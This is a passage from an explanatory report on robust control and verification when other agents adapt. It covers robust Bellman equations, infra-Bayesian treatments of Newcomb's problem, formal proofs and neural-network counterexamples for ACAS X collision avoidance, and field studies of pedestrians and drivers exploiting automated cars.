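the best expected total reward that any controller K can secure against the worst adversary A. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Since the adversary's choice comes second, it can depend on everything about K. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, say explicitly that the adversary knows the controller's policy.

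The permitted set also needs a structure called rectangularity. Under SA-rectangularity, each pair of state and action has its own set of distributions, and the adversary may combine choices from these sets freely. Under S-rectangularity, each state has its own set, but the choices for different actions within a state may be linked. In Wang and colleagues' example, a shop orders stock and an adversary controls demand. An S-rectangular adversary can make demand depend on the shop's current stock, but not on today's order. An SA-rectangular adversary can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one, which customers who never see the order could not do.

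The two structures correspond to two rows of the matching pennies table. An SA-rectangular adversary acts after seeing the controller's action, so the controller gains nothing by randomising. An S-rectangular adversary must fix its response to every possible action in advance, knowing only the probability of each action, so randomising can help.

Solving such a problem directly would mean searching over whole policies. The robust Bellman equation reduces it to one small problem per state. In its SA-rectangular form it is

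V(x) = max_u [ r(x, u) + γ min_{p∈P(x,u)} E_p V(x′) ],

where P(x, u) is the permitted set and x′ the next state. Whether the solution equals the true optimum depends on what each player can remember. Wang and colleagues consider players who use the full history, players who use only the current state and the time, and stationary players, who use the current state alone. Combining these with four types of model gives 36 cases, and the equation gives the right answer in 31.

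| Adversary's set | Controller | Cases where the equation holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-rectangular | Random or not | 9 of 9 | Nowhere |
| S-rectangular, convex | Random | 9 of 9 | Nowhere |
| S-rectangular, not convex | Random | 7 of 9 | Controller with a history or a clock, stationary adversary |
| S-rectangular, convex or not | Not random | 6 of 9 | The same two cases, and controller with a history against an adversary with only a clock |

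In all five failures, the controller has more information than the adversary and can exploit it. In one counterexample, the controller repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which leads to a reward of 1 and the other to a reward of −1. A stationary adversary has to choose which is which once, and can't change it later. The controller tries an action at random, keeps it if the result is good, and switches if it is bad, so from the second try on it gets 1 every time. With γ = 0.9 its expected total is about 3.8, while the equation gives 0, because under the equation the adversary can swap the two actions at every visit.

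Wang and colleagues prove that the equation never overstates what the controller can secure. It can understate it, but not when the adversary remembers at least as much as the controller does. They also describe a policy that first explores to estimate a stationary adversary's probabilities, then acts on the estimate. Over a long enough period, this policy does almost as well as possible, but only because the adversary can't respond. The estimate would go out of date around drivers who adapt.

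Under SA-rectangularity, an adversary with a perfect memory does no better than a stationary one. Let V solve the equation, let K* choose the maximising action in each state, and let p* be the minimising distribution for each pair of state and action. Suppose first that K* faces an adversary who remembers everything. Whatever has happened so far, the adversary must pick the next distribution from the same set P(x, u), so

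r(x, u) + γ E V(x′) ≥ V(x).

Applying this at every step shows that K* earns at least V(x₀) in total. Suppose a stationary adversary always uses p*. For any action by any controller, r(x, u) + γ E V(x′) is at most V(x), so no controller earns more than V(x₀) against this adversary. K* therefore earns exactly V(x₀) against it, and an adversary with memory can't make K* earn less. The same reasoning, worked backwards from step N, bounds the probability of reaching a bad state within N steps.

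Memory doesn't help this adversary, because the past never changes what it may do next. In a traffic model, a driver with a hundred encounters has the same options as a beginner. If drivers discover only after months that a 7-metre gap works, the engineer has to allow 7-metre gaps from the start or add the drivers' experience to the state.

Wang and colleagues suggest SA-rectangularity for cases such as a car at a junction, where turning left and going straight lead to different surroundings. They recommend a history-dependent adversary when the real system has hidden variables. They warn that too strong an adversary makes the controller impractically cautious, since it is then designed for events that can't happen.

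### Turning a policy-dependent world into a fixed set

The opposite approach is to model how the surroundings depend on the policy. Bell and colleagues imagine a company whose cars choose at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, without other drivers knowing which. The cars have fewer accidents on careful days, so the company adopts the careful style everywhere. Other drivers then adapt by cutting in more often, which lengthens journeys and removes some of the safety benefit.

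When transition probabilities and rewards depend on the whole policy as well as the state and action, the ordinary Bellman equation no longer identifies the best policy. Standard learning algorithms that estimate the value of each action may never settle on a policy. If they do, each of the policy's actions must be best given how others respond to that policy. Such a policy can still be a poor one, as Newcomb's problem shows. A player can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1. The opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the player to leave the transparent box, and nothing otherwise. Once the boxes are filled, taking both always yields $1 more. But against a perfect predictor, a player whose policy is to take only the opaque box gets $10, while one whose policy is to take both gets $1.

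An engineer can convert a problem in which others adapt to the controller into an ordinary worst-case problem. Let E_π be the set of behaviours that others adopt around controller π, and take the union of E_π over all controllers. This union doesn't depend on the choice of controller, and it contains the behaviour around each one, so a worst-case guarantee over the union covers adaptation.

Using the union makes the guarantee more cautious than necessary, because each controller is also checked against responses to the others. Suppose drivers leave at least 7 metres in front of a car that always yields and at least 9 metres in front of an assertive one. The union contains 7-metre gaps, so the assertive car must be safe with them too, even though drivers never leave it so little room. In Newcomb's problem, this extra caution changes the decision. The union contains both a full and an empty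 opaque box, so the worst case is $0 for taking one box and $1 for taking both. A player who maximises the worst case takes both boxes and gets $1 instead of the $10 from taking only the opaque box.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions under uncertainty, has a construction that removes this slack. Its hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, and an agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected value. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the construction, which makes a copy of the environment for each possible policy and writes that policy into it. If the agent acts differently from the policy written into a copy, the run ends with an infinite reward, called Nirvana. An adversary minimizing the agent's reward therefore avoids every copy in which the agent would reach Nirvana, which leaves the copy that matches the agent's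 real policy.

| Choice | Copy that expects one box | Copy that expects both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $10 | Nirvana | $10 |
| Take both | Nirvana | $1 | $1 |

The agent now takes one box. The reward for a mismatch has to outweigh whatever the adversary could gain by using the wrong copy. According to *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, an infinite reward is always large enough, but a reward of 1 per step forever can be too small if the predicted situation is very unlikely or far in the future.

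This construction requires someone to supply E_π for every policy, which for the cut-in means knowing what gap drivers will leave in front of each possible controller. The worst-case approach was meant to avoid the need for that knowledge. The construction also excludes drivers who are mistaken about the car. For example, a driver who mistakes the assertive car for the yielding one may leave only 7 metres. The plain union covers that driver, but the Nirvana version does so only if the engineer has included such mistakes in the assertive car's own copy.

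Predictors can also be imperfect. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an infra-Bayesian program that played Newcomb's problem with these payoffs against predictors of varying accuracy. Taking one box is better if the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time, and taking both is better below that. The program made the better choice at every accuracy, but its designers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it did not need to learn anything.

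### What a larger set costs

Aryal and colleagues also measured how much reward caution gives up. Their program chose repeatedly between two options that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In a risky world, the first option also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The program was designed for the worse of the two worlds, while a conventional Bayesian program started with an estimate of how likely the risky one was. When 99 percent of worlds were risky but the Bayesian program's estimate was 1 percent, it had a catastrophe rate of 65 percent, against 4 percent for the cautious program. With a correct estimate, it did exactly as well as the cautious one. When 99 percent of worlds were safe and the Bayesian program's estimate was correct, the cautious program's median shortfall from the best possible result was 39.6, against 0.4 for the Bayesian program.

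In the cut-in example, the guarantee limits the car's speed. The required gap is the distance the car covers in its 0.6-second reaction time, so the highest speed at which the guarantee holds is the smallest permitted gap divided by 0.6 seconds.

| Smallest gap in the set | Highest speed | Time per kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| 9 m | 15.0 m/s (54 km/h) | 67 s |
| 8.4 m | 14.0 m/s (50 km/h) | 71 s |
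| 7 m | 11.7 m/s (42 km/h) | 86 s |
| 5 m | 8.3 m/s (30 km/h) | 120 s |
| 3 m | 5.0 m/s (18 km/h) | 200 s |

To allow for 7-metre gaps, the car must slow from 14 to about 11.7 m/s, which makes each kilometre take 20 percent longer. The company could instead use faster hardware, because a car that reacts in 0.5 seconds can handle a 7-metre gap at 14 m/s. It could also slow the car only when another vehicle is alongside and able to cut in. But a driver who knows that rule can keep the car at about 11.7 m/s by staying next to it.

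If the engineer included every physically possible gap, the formula would give a speed close to zero, because cars can cut in with almost no space to spare. The engineer must therefore choose the smallest gap in the set based on some belief about what drivers are willing to do. A similar choice arose in aircraft collision-avoidance proofs that let the other pilot manoeuvre, and some roboticists try to keep the set of behaviours small by modelling what other people want. With the limit at 7 metres, the guarantee holds whatever drivers learn about the car, as long as they don't start leaving smaller gaps.

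## What changed in the aircraft collision-avoidance proofs when the other pilot could manoeuvre?

The first proofs about ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision, assumed that the other aircraft would fly in a straight line at constant speed. A later proof lets the other pilot manoeuvre freely, up to a limit on acceleration. This proof holds only if the aircraft with ACAS X can out-accelerate the other one and its pilot is willing to climb or descend harder than the system's minimum.

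ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large passenger aircraft must carry today. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe such systems as the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control, and report that both TCAS and ACAS X have become international standards. Engineers call the aircraft carrying the system the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, gives only vertical advice, such as to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The drone version, ACAS Xu, can also tell the aircraft to turn. In the airliner proofs, the bad set consists of near mid-air collisions, in which the two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other.

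The ACAS X controller is a large table of scores. Its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process in which both aircraft climb, descend or turn with certain probabilities. They set a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for an advisory, because needless warnings distract pilots. In flight, the controller issues the advisory with the best expected score. A good expected score doesn't rule out a collision, so researchers set out to prove which advisories are safe in every case a model allows.

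### Safe regions around a straight-flying intruder

The table has about 648 billion entries, too many to follow every possible flight from each one. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) instead worked out a safe region for each advisory, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory can't have a near collision.

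Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and approaching head-on at 800 ft/s. The ownship's pilot receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at g/4 or more, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so g/4 is about 8 ft/s². The slowest climb that complies takes 3.1 seconds to reach 25 ft/s. After that, the height gained by time t is

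25t − 25²/(2 × 8.05) ≈ 25t − 39 ft,

which reaches 100 ft after about 5.55 seconds. The ownship needs that height by the time the horizontal distance has shrunk to 500 ft. The advisory is therefore safe if the aircraft start more than 500 + 800 × 5.55 ≈ 4,940 ft apart. Every other climb that complies is higher at each moment, so it is safe too. A pilot who flies level for five seconds before responding needs another 4,000 ft.

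In general, let r be the horizontal distance, r_v the closing speed, h the intruder's height relative to the ownship, and h_n(t) the height gained in the slowest compliant climb. In coordinates that move with the intruder, a state is in the safe region of a climb advisory if at every time t

|r − r_v t| > 500 ft or h_n(t) − h > 100 ft.

Jeannin and colleagues proved this correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The theorem has the form P → [α]Q, which means that if P holds at the start, Q holds after every run of α. P is the condition that the aircraft is in the safe region of the current advisory, and Q is the condition that there is no near collision. The program α allows any series of advisories that each pass the safe-region test, and any ownship flight that complies with them.

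The researchers then compared the table with the safe regions. With a pilot delay of three seconds, 97.7 percent of entries either passed or had no alternative that would pass. In the other 2.3 percent, about 15 billion entries, the table's advisory failed although another was provably safe. In one case, the ownship would have climbed past the intruder's altitude in time, but the advisory "do not climb" levelled it off on a collision course. The designers traced the fault largely to the table's estimate of horizontal timing and began to improve it.

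Many of the failures were not real dangers, because ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore proved a second kind of region correct. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe for the next few seconds and some later advisory can then keep the aircraft safe from then on. Under this test, the number of failures fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration.

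All of these results assume that the intruder keeps a constant velocity. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that their model doesn't allow the intruder to turn or react, so it can't handle an intruder with its own collision-avoidance system. Because the modelled intruder flies straight in every situation, the proof leaves out reactions as well as adaptation. They defended the assumption by arguing that most planes fly straight most of the time.

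The formula above refers to all future times, which works in a proof but not on an aircraft's computer, so the researchers also wrote an equivalent version that a program can evaluate quickly. Carrying the safety proof over to that version took more than 200 manual proof commands. In *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, Prebet and Platzer (2026) reduced the number to 16, working with the original model, in which the intruder flies straight.

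### Neural networks that collide with a straight-flying intruder

The ACAS Xu table takes up a lot of memory, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate it using about 1,000 times less. Each network covers one of five previous advisories and one of nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Once a second, the system runs the matching network, which takes the distance between the aircraft, two angles and the two speeds, and outputs a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn.

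These networks have long been a benchmark for open-loop verification. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the competition still used them, with ten properties that gave 186 tasks. One of the original properties requires a network to command a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, but a network can satisfy this property and still turn too late.

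Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the closed loop under assumptions that favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the ownship carried out every command instantly and exactly, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew straight. They checked for collisions once a second, counting any entry into a cylinder of radius 500 ft around the aircraft as a collision.

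They divided all the collision states into 1,267,200 small sets and searched backwards from each one. At each step, they computed exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the turn command then in force, and kept only those earlier states in which the networks would have issued that command. If no earlier states remained, no encounter could end in that set. If the search reached a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the system's range, it had found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

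The hard step is determining what a network does across a continuous set of states. Bak and Tran avoided it by rounding the state to a grid before the network received it. The first grid had steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees. Each small set then contained a limited number of grid states, so they could run the network on every one. Rounding changes the controller slightly, so they replayed each collision with the original networks. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and searched again. This method, quantized backreachability, eventually produces either a proof for the rounded system or a real collision in the original one.

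The verification usually found real collisions in less than a minute. In one, a fast intruder hit a slow ownship even though the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range. In another, the ownship was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back. The proof succeeded when Bak and Tran restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. This proof took about 32 minutes and applies to the rounded system. The proof failed again for speeds from 950 to 1,000 ft/s, and the original networks had a collision at 964 ft/s.

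Random testing would probably have missed that case. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters and found an average of 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07 when their vertical separation was changing. Even in 150 million simulations of each type, no collision involved an ownship faster than about 452 ft/s.

A collision with a straight-flying intruder is also a failure in any model that allows straight flight among other manoeuvres, so a larger uncertainty set would not have made the networks safe. The restricted proof, however, doesn't carry over, because a turning intruder adds unchecked cases. Bak and Tran note that a faster intruder that manoeuvres adversarially can clearly defeat the system.

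The failures concern research prototypes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which studies how to certify such neural networks, uses two related open-source sets of them, HCAS and VCAS, and describes them as proof-of-concept implementations inspired by early versions of ACAS X. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) shrinks the table with a graph of yes-or-no tests instead of networks. The choice between networks and a graph affects only the controller, so an engineer would still have to decide what the intruder may do.

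### An intruder that chooses its own acceleration

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) dropped the assumption that the intruder flies straight for the airliner version. It uses differential game logic, which extends the earlier proofs' logic to two players who decide independently. The theorem still has the form P → [α]Q, but α is now a game. The formula means that from every state satisfying P, the ownship has a winning strategy, so it can choose its moves to make Q hold whatever the intruder does.

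The order of moves in the proof favours the intruder. An adversary first picks any advisory that passes the safe-region test, so the proof covers every such advisory. The ownship's pilot then chooses a vertical acceleration of at most a_max in either direction. Finally, the intruder chooses an acceleration of at most c in either direction, and may change it any number of times before the pilot chooses again. The pilot therefore has to commit to a manoeuvre that stays safe whatever the intruder does next within that limit. Cleaveland and colleagues chose this order because ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration.

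Let a_lo be the acceleration that the earlier proofs required of the pilot, normally g/4. The winning strategy is to accelerate in the advised direction at a_lo + c until the vertical speed relative to the intruder reaches the target, and then to keep accelerating at c. Even if the intruder accelerates the same way at its limit, the ownship gains on it at

(a_lo + c) − c = a_lo.

The pilot compensates for the intruder's manoeuvres by accelerating harder, so the encounter, measured relative to the intruder, is at least as safe as the one in the earlier proof. The formula for the safe region therefore stays the same.

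Suppose two aircraft meet head-on, starting 5,000 ft apart, just inside the safe region, and c is g/8, about 4 ft/s². The horizontal distance shrinks to 500 ft after 5.6 seconds. By then, a pilot who makes the slowest compliant climb has climbed 102 ft. If the intruder has been pulling up at g/8, it has climbed 64 ft, which leaves 38 ft between them vertically. A pilot who accelerates at 3g/8, as the strategy requires, still has 102 ft of vertical separation. Starting further away would not help the first pilot, because the gap never exceeds 39 ft if the intruder keeps pulling up.

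The game theorem allows the intruder to manoeuvre, but it guarantees less about the ownship than the 2015 theorem did. The 2015 theorem covered every flight that complied with the advisory. The game theorem establishes only that a safe flight exists, and a pilot who does the minimum needed to comply might not follow it.

Cleaveland and colleagues proved several versions, which differ in what the intruder may do and in whether each advisory must be safe forever.

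| Intruder's freedom | Pilot's winning strategy | What the proof requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accelerate at a_lo to the target, then hold | Start in the safe region |
| Vertical, up to c | Accelerate at a_lo + c to the target, then at c | a_max ≥ a_lo + c |
| Horizontal closing speed, from 0 to a maximum | Accelerate at a_lo to the target, then hold | A region that is safe for every closing speed |
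| Vertical, with later advisories allowed | Accelerate at a_lo + c to the target, and correct if above the advised range | Also a_up > a_lo + 2c |

Here a_up is the largest acceleration that the pilot may use in following an advisory, usually g/2.

Letting the intruder manoeuvre horizontally shrinks the safe region, because the ownship cannot manoeuvre horizontally to compensate. If the intruder in the example can raise the closing speed from 800 to 1,000 ft/s, the aircraft must start about 6,050 ft apart instead of 4,940. This version of the theorem still excludes an intruder that turns round and chases the ownship. The versions that let the intruder manoeuvre vertically assume a constant closing speed, so none of the theorems allows both kinds of manoeuvre at once.

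The models also limit accelerations but not climb rates. Against an intruder that pulls up at g/8 for 20 seconds, the winning strategy requires the ownship to reach about 6,300 ft/min, whereas the strongest ACAS X advisory is for 2,500 ft/min.

### Why the intruder must be less manoeuvrable

If the intruder's acceleration limit c is larger than the ownship's limit a_max, no proof can show that the ownship always escapes. The intruder can match any manoeuvre the ownship makes and still accelerate harder, so it can close any vertical gap if it has enough time. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore treat the limit c as necessary for any meaningful theorem. The ownship may still be safe in a particular encounter, for example because the aircraft pass each other before the gap closes.

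The condition a_max ≥ a_lo + c is stricter than this because it requires a_max to exceed c by at least a_lo, which excludes two aircraft of equal ability. If both can accelerate at g/2 and a_lo is g/4, the theorem applies only if the intruder uses at most g/4, half its capability. If later advisories are allowed, the intruder must stay below g/8.

The choice of c, the limit on the intruder's manoeuvres, determines how well the guarantee holds when others learn. If c is the most that the intruder's wings and engines can produce, the pilot can't exceed it even after memorising the whole ACAS X table, so the general argument for worst-case guarantees applies. If the intruder is another airliner and the engineer sets c at half its capability, the limit describes how pilots usually fly, and a pilot could exceed it in a single manoeuvre.

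Such a bound on pilots is still more believable than the minimum gap in the cut-in example. A driver gets ahead by cutting in closer, but a pilot who learns how ACAS X behaves gains nothing by steering towards the other aircraft, so deliberate exploitation is unlikely. Cleaveland and colleagues make the same point about motive, but they still model an adversary because pilots who both want to avoid a collision can mistakenly choose conflicting manoeuvres. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice.

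The ownship's pilot is more likely to adapt than the other pilot. The earlier proofs assume that the ownship's pilot responds to most advisories within five seconds and with an acceleration of at least g/4, and the game's winning strategy requires even more. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS has produced many nuisance alerts as traffic has grown denser, and that such alerts can make pilots lose trust in a system. A pilot who has learned to doubt the alerts may respond late or weakly. In the head-on example, each extra second of delay brings the aircraft another 800 ft closer together.

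Requiring every advisory to be safe forever leads to strong advisories that come early and often, and Cleaveland and colleagues warn that pilots may then ignore them altogether. Their later models therefore allow a mild advisory if the system can correct it in time.

### Checking the premises in flight

An aircraft can check some of these premises in flight with a monitor like the one Strauss and Mitsch proposed for cars. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) present a method for producing such monitors, in which a theorem prover derives the monitor's test from a verified model and proves the test correct. According to *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), the monitor checks whether the model, starting from the previous sample's measurements, could have produced the current ones.

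The intruder with c = g/8 can change its vertical speed by at most about 4 ft/s between samples taken one second apart. If the speed changes by 8 ft/s, no permitted acceleration can explain it, and the monitor reports a violation. With real sensors, the test must also allow for measurement error, or it would raise false alarms.

The aircraft's options depend on whose behaviour departed from the model. If the ownship's controller chose an action that the verified model forbids, a monitor between the controller and the actuators can veto it and switch to a safe fallback, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) gives a proof that a suitable fallback can recover from this kind of violation. The guarantee still holds because the model of the surroundings is still correct.

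Jeannin and colleagues proposed a check for ACAS X in which a program would compare the table's advisory with the safe regions and replace it if necessary. This works only where a safe replacement exists. In their 2016 comparison, between 11 and 14 billion entries had no advisory that passed even the safeable test.

If the intruder, rather than the ownship, has departed from the model, overriding the ownship's controller can't make the proof's assumption about the intruder true again. The fallback may still be the best action, but its proof relied on the same model. Cleaveland and colleagues include a partial remedy in their later models, where the ownship uses an estimate of the intruder's acceleration and can change its strategy if the intruder exceeds that estimate. The safe regions are formulas in c, so an engineer could also prepare for a larger c in advance and have the system switch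 to it.

The switch comes after the intruder has gained an advantage. Suppose the intruder in the 5,000-ft encounter pulls up at g/4 instead of g/8. The monitor detects this after one second, and the pilot immediately increases the ownship's acceleration from 3g/8 to g/2. The aircraft still come within 500 ft horizontally while only about 90 ft apart vertically, which is a near collision. From 5,400 ft, the same response would have left them about 103 ft apart vertically. The system therefore has to allow for that extra distance from the start to benefit from the monitor.

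This kind of monitor also can't detect that a pilot has learned something until the pilot acts on it. An operator could notice earlier by using flight records to track how often intruders come close to the limit c and how long the ownship's pilots take to respond.

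## What do road users do once they know a car will yield?

Pedestrians who know that a car will stop for them can walk out in front of it, and drivers can cut in closer. Researchers have found some evidence of both around automated cars, though few have followed the same people as they learn. The verification premises that could fail are those that depend on habit, such as how much room drivers leave and how often the road ahead clears.

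### Chicken at the crosswalk

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies the game to a pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk. Each can go first or yield, and a collision hurts the pedestrian far more than the people in the car. On most streets, pedestrians let cars go first even where the law gives them priority, because the driver may be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car has no such driver and obeys the law, so a pedestrian can safely cross in front of it whenever it has enough room to brake.

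Some invented payoffs for the pedestrian show where the change comes from.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 1 | −50 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0 | 0 |

If the car yields with probability p, crossing is worth p − 50(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p exceeds 50/51, or about 98 percent. A pedestrian therefore waits for a driver who yields 95 percent of the time, since crossing is worth −1.55, but always crosses in front of a car that always yields, where crossing is worth 1. The threshold is higher for pedestrians who consider a crash worse. Someone who values a crash at −1,000,000 instead of −50 needs to be 99.9999 percent sure that the car will yield, so even a small doubt about human drivers stops most people from crossing.

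A pedestrian can reach the threshold by watching cars. Someone who starts out considering every value of p equally likely should estimate it at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after seeing n cars, all of which yielded. The estimate passes 50/51 at the fiftieth car. From then on, the pedestrian crosses in the same situation in which they used to wait, so their response rule has changed. If they believe an announcement that the cars always stop, they can skip the fifty observations.

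Pedestrians also have to recognise that a car is automated. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, Millard-Ball expected people to remain cautious while they couldn't tell automated cars from others. If human drivers yield 90 percent of the time and all cars look alike, crossing is worthwhile only when more than about 80 percent of cars are automated. Today's robotaxis are easier to spot, since Waymo's carry large sensors on the roof and sides.

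A game of chicken can also end with the pedestrian yielding. *Expectation vs. Reality*, a 2024 paper on verifying games in which players' expectations affect their payoffs, models a similar crossing and always finds an equilibrium in which the vehicle keeps its speed and the pedestrian waits. A car that stops for everyone can't make a pedestrian wait once the pedestrian knows the rule. Millard-Ball's result was a prediction from a model, and he told his university, UC Santa Cruz, that he had not yet tried it on a real car.

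### A small chance of not yielding

With the payoffs above, a car could deter pedestrians by refusing to yield in slightly more than one encounter in 51. Soni and Fox tested a controller based on this idea in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026). They wanted to solve the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot that stops for everyone makes little or no progress.

The Sequential Chicken model divides the approach into turns. On each turn, the pedestrian and the vehicle each choose to go slow or fast without knowing the other's choice. Yielding loses time, and the model counts a collision as a larger loss, also measured in seconds. It works backwards from the meeting point to find, for every pair of positions, the probabilities of going slow or fast at which neither side could do better by changing its strategy. Each side becomes more likely to yield as they get closer,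 but there is always some chance that neither will.

The remaining chance that the vehicle won't yield makes pedestrians hesitate, but it conflicts with a worst-case guarantee, which has to hold even when the pedestrian keeps walking and the vehicle randomly chooses to keep going. Soni and Fox suggest avoiding this conflict by threatening something milder than a collision. People dislike a vehicle coming very close, so a controller could risk close passes and still keep collisions in the bad set.

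In the experiment, 27 people each crossed the path of a small automated vehicle 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, the pedestrians had to take small steps, and a person on board could cut the power. The pedestrian and vehicle were on course to meet in 572 of the recorded data points, and in 57 percent of these the pedestrian eventually went first. The model fitted best when the pedestrian's penalty for arriving together was equivalent to only three seconds of lost time, which makes sense if people were avoiding discomfort and didn't expect to be hurt.

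The operator on board had to make three emergency stops. The participants involved said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. They had read about it in their instructions, so they could exploit it without practice.

### Cut-ins in front of robotaxis

The most direct evidence about drivers comes from Alhuraish and colleagues, who analysed 25,906 recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, each 9.1 seconds long. Waymo's cars recorded the traffic around them, so the same recordings contain cut-ins in front of both the robotaxi and nearby human-driven cars. A program identified cut-ins by finding vehicles that moved into a lane less than 25 metres ahead of another vehicle.

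| | In front of the robotaxi | In front of human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins found | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The comparison at similar speeds includes only cases in which the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. That left 291 cut-ins in front of the robotaxi and 1,007 in front of human-driven cars. The two-metre difference in gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups overlap heavily: if you picked one cut-in from each at random, the robotaxi would have the smaller gap about 57 percent of the time.

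A worst-case proof depends on the smallest gaps, and gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the robotaxi than in front of human-driven cars. Real traffic has no 9-metre minimum like the one in the worked example, since one in seven gaps in front of human-driven cars was under 5 metres. An uncertainty set that covered those drivers would already have included most of what drivers did around the robotaxi, but it would have made the car very slow. The shift in the middle of the range would be a bigger problem for a probabilistic guarantee based on human-driven traffic.

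The gap is also only one of the quantities in the proof. Alhuraish and colleagues read the larger speed difference as drivers closing in on the robotaxi faster, and take it as a sign of exploitation. But they define it as the speed of the car cutting in minus the speed of the car behind, so a positive value means that the new car is pulling away. For a car travelling at v when another enters at v₂, the safe-distance formula gives

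gap ≥ 0.6v + (v² − v₂²)/(2b).

With v = 14 m/s and b = 7 m/s², a car that enters 6.9 km/h faster needs a gap of 4.3 metres, and one that enters 3.8 km/h faster needs 6.2 metres. The median gaps exceed these by about 3.3 metres in front of the robotaxi and 3.4 metres in front of a human-driven car. This calculation is rough because it combines medians and applies one speed to both groups, but it suggests that drivers may have accepted smaller gaps partly because they were going faster. Matching the speed of the car behind doesn't remove that difference.

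An engineer should also check the measurements before relying on them. The study reports a median minimum distance of 12.10 metres during lane changes in front of the robotaxi, which is larger than the median gap at entry, even though the minimum over a manoeuvre can't be larger than the distance at any moment within it.

The choice of recordings may matter too. Alhuraish and colleagues kept only recordings in which the robotaxi held at least 5 m/s for five seconds, but set no such condition for the human-driven cars that others cut in front of. Some of those cars may have been in slow queues, where tiny gaps are common, and this could explain why gaps under 5 metres were more frequent in front of them. The researchers also note that the robotaxi keeps a longer distance from the car ahead, which may create openings that other drivers don't leave.

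The study compares two groups and doesn't follow individual drivers, so it can't show whether drivers learned to cut in closer between their first meeting with a robotaxi and their tenth. Recordings of the same drivers over several months would show that. Recordings of the same streets before and after the robotaxis arrived would at least show whether traffic as a whole had changed.

Even proof that drivers had changed their behavior would not show why they did. Some may cut in because they know the robotaxi will yield. Others may have noticed that it brakes smoothly and reliably, and correctly concluded that a smaller gap is safe. Both groups leave the same gap today, but they would probably respond differently to a new controller. If the car began to close gaps, drivers who had been exploiting its yielding would have a reason to leave more room, while those who trusted its brakes would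 have less reason to, as long as it still braked well.

### The same car with a different label

An experiment can separate the effect of what drivers believe about a car from the effect of how it drives. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which 18 men in the Netherlands drove their own cars on a quiet road shared with a Toyota Prius. The same professional driver drove the Prius at the same speeds in every run. In some runs, the Prius had a fake sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver held the wheel low, where his hands were hard to see.

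In each run, the Prius approached at 40 km/h while the participant waited in a car park. The participant lowered a hand at the last moment he would still have pulled out in front of it. Participants accepted significantly smaller gaps when the car looked automated. However, they only signalled, and people may accept smaller gaps when signalling than when driving.

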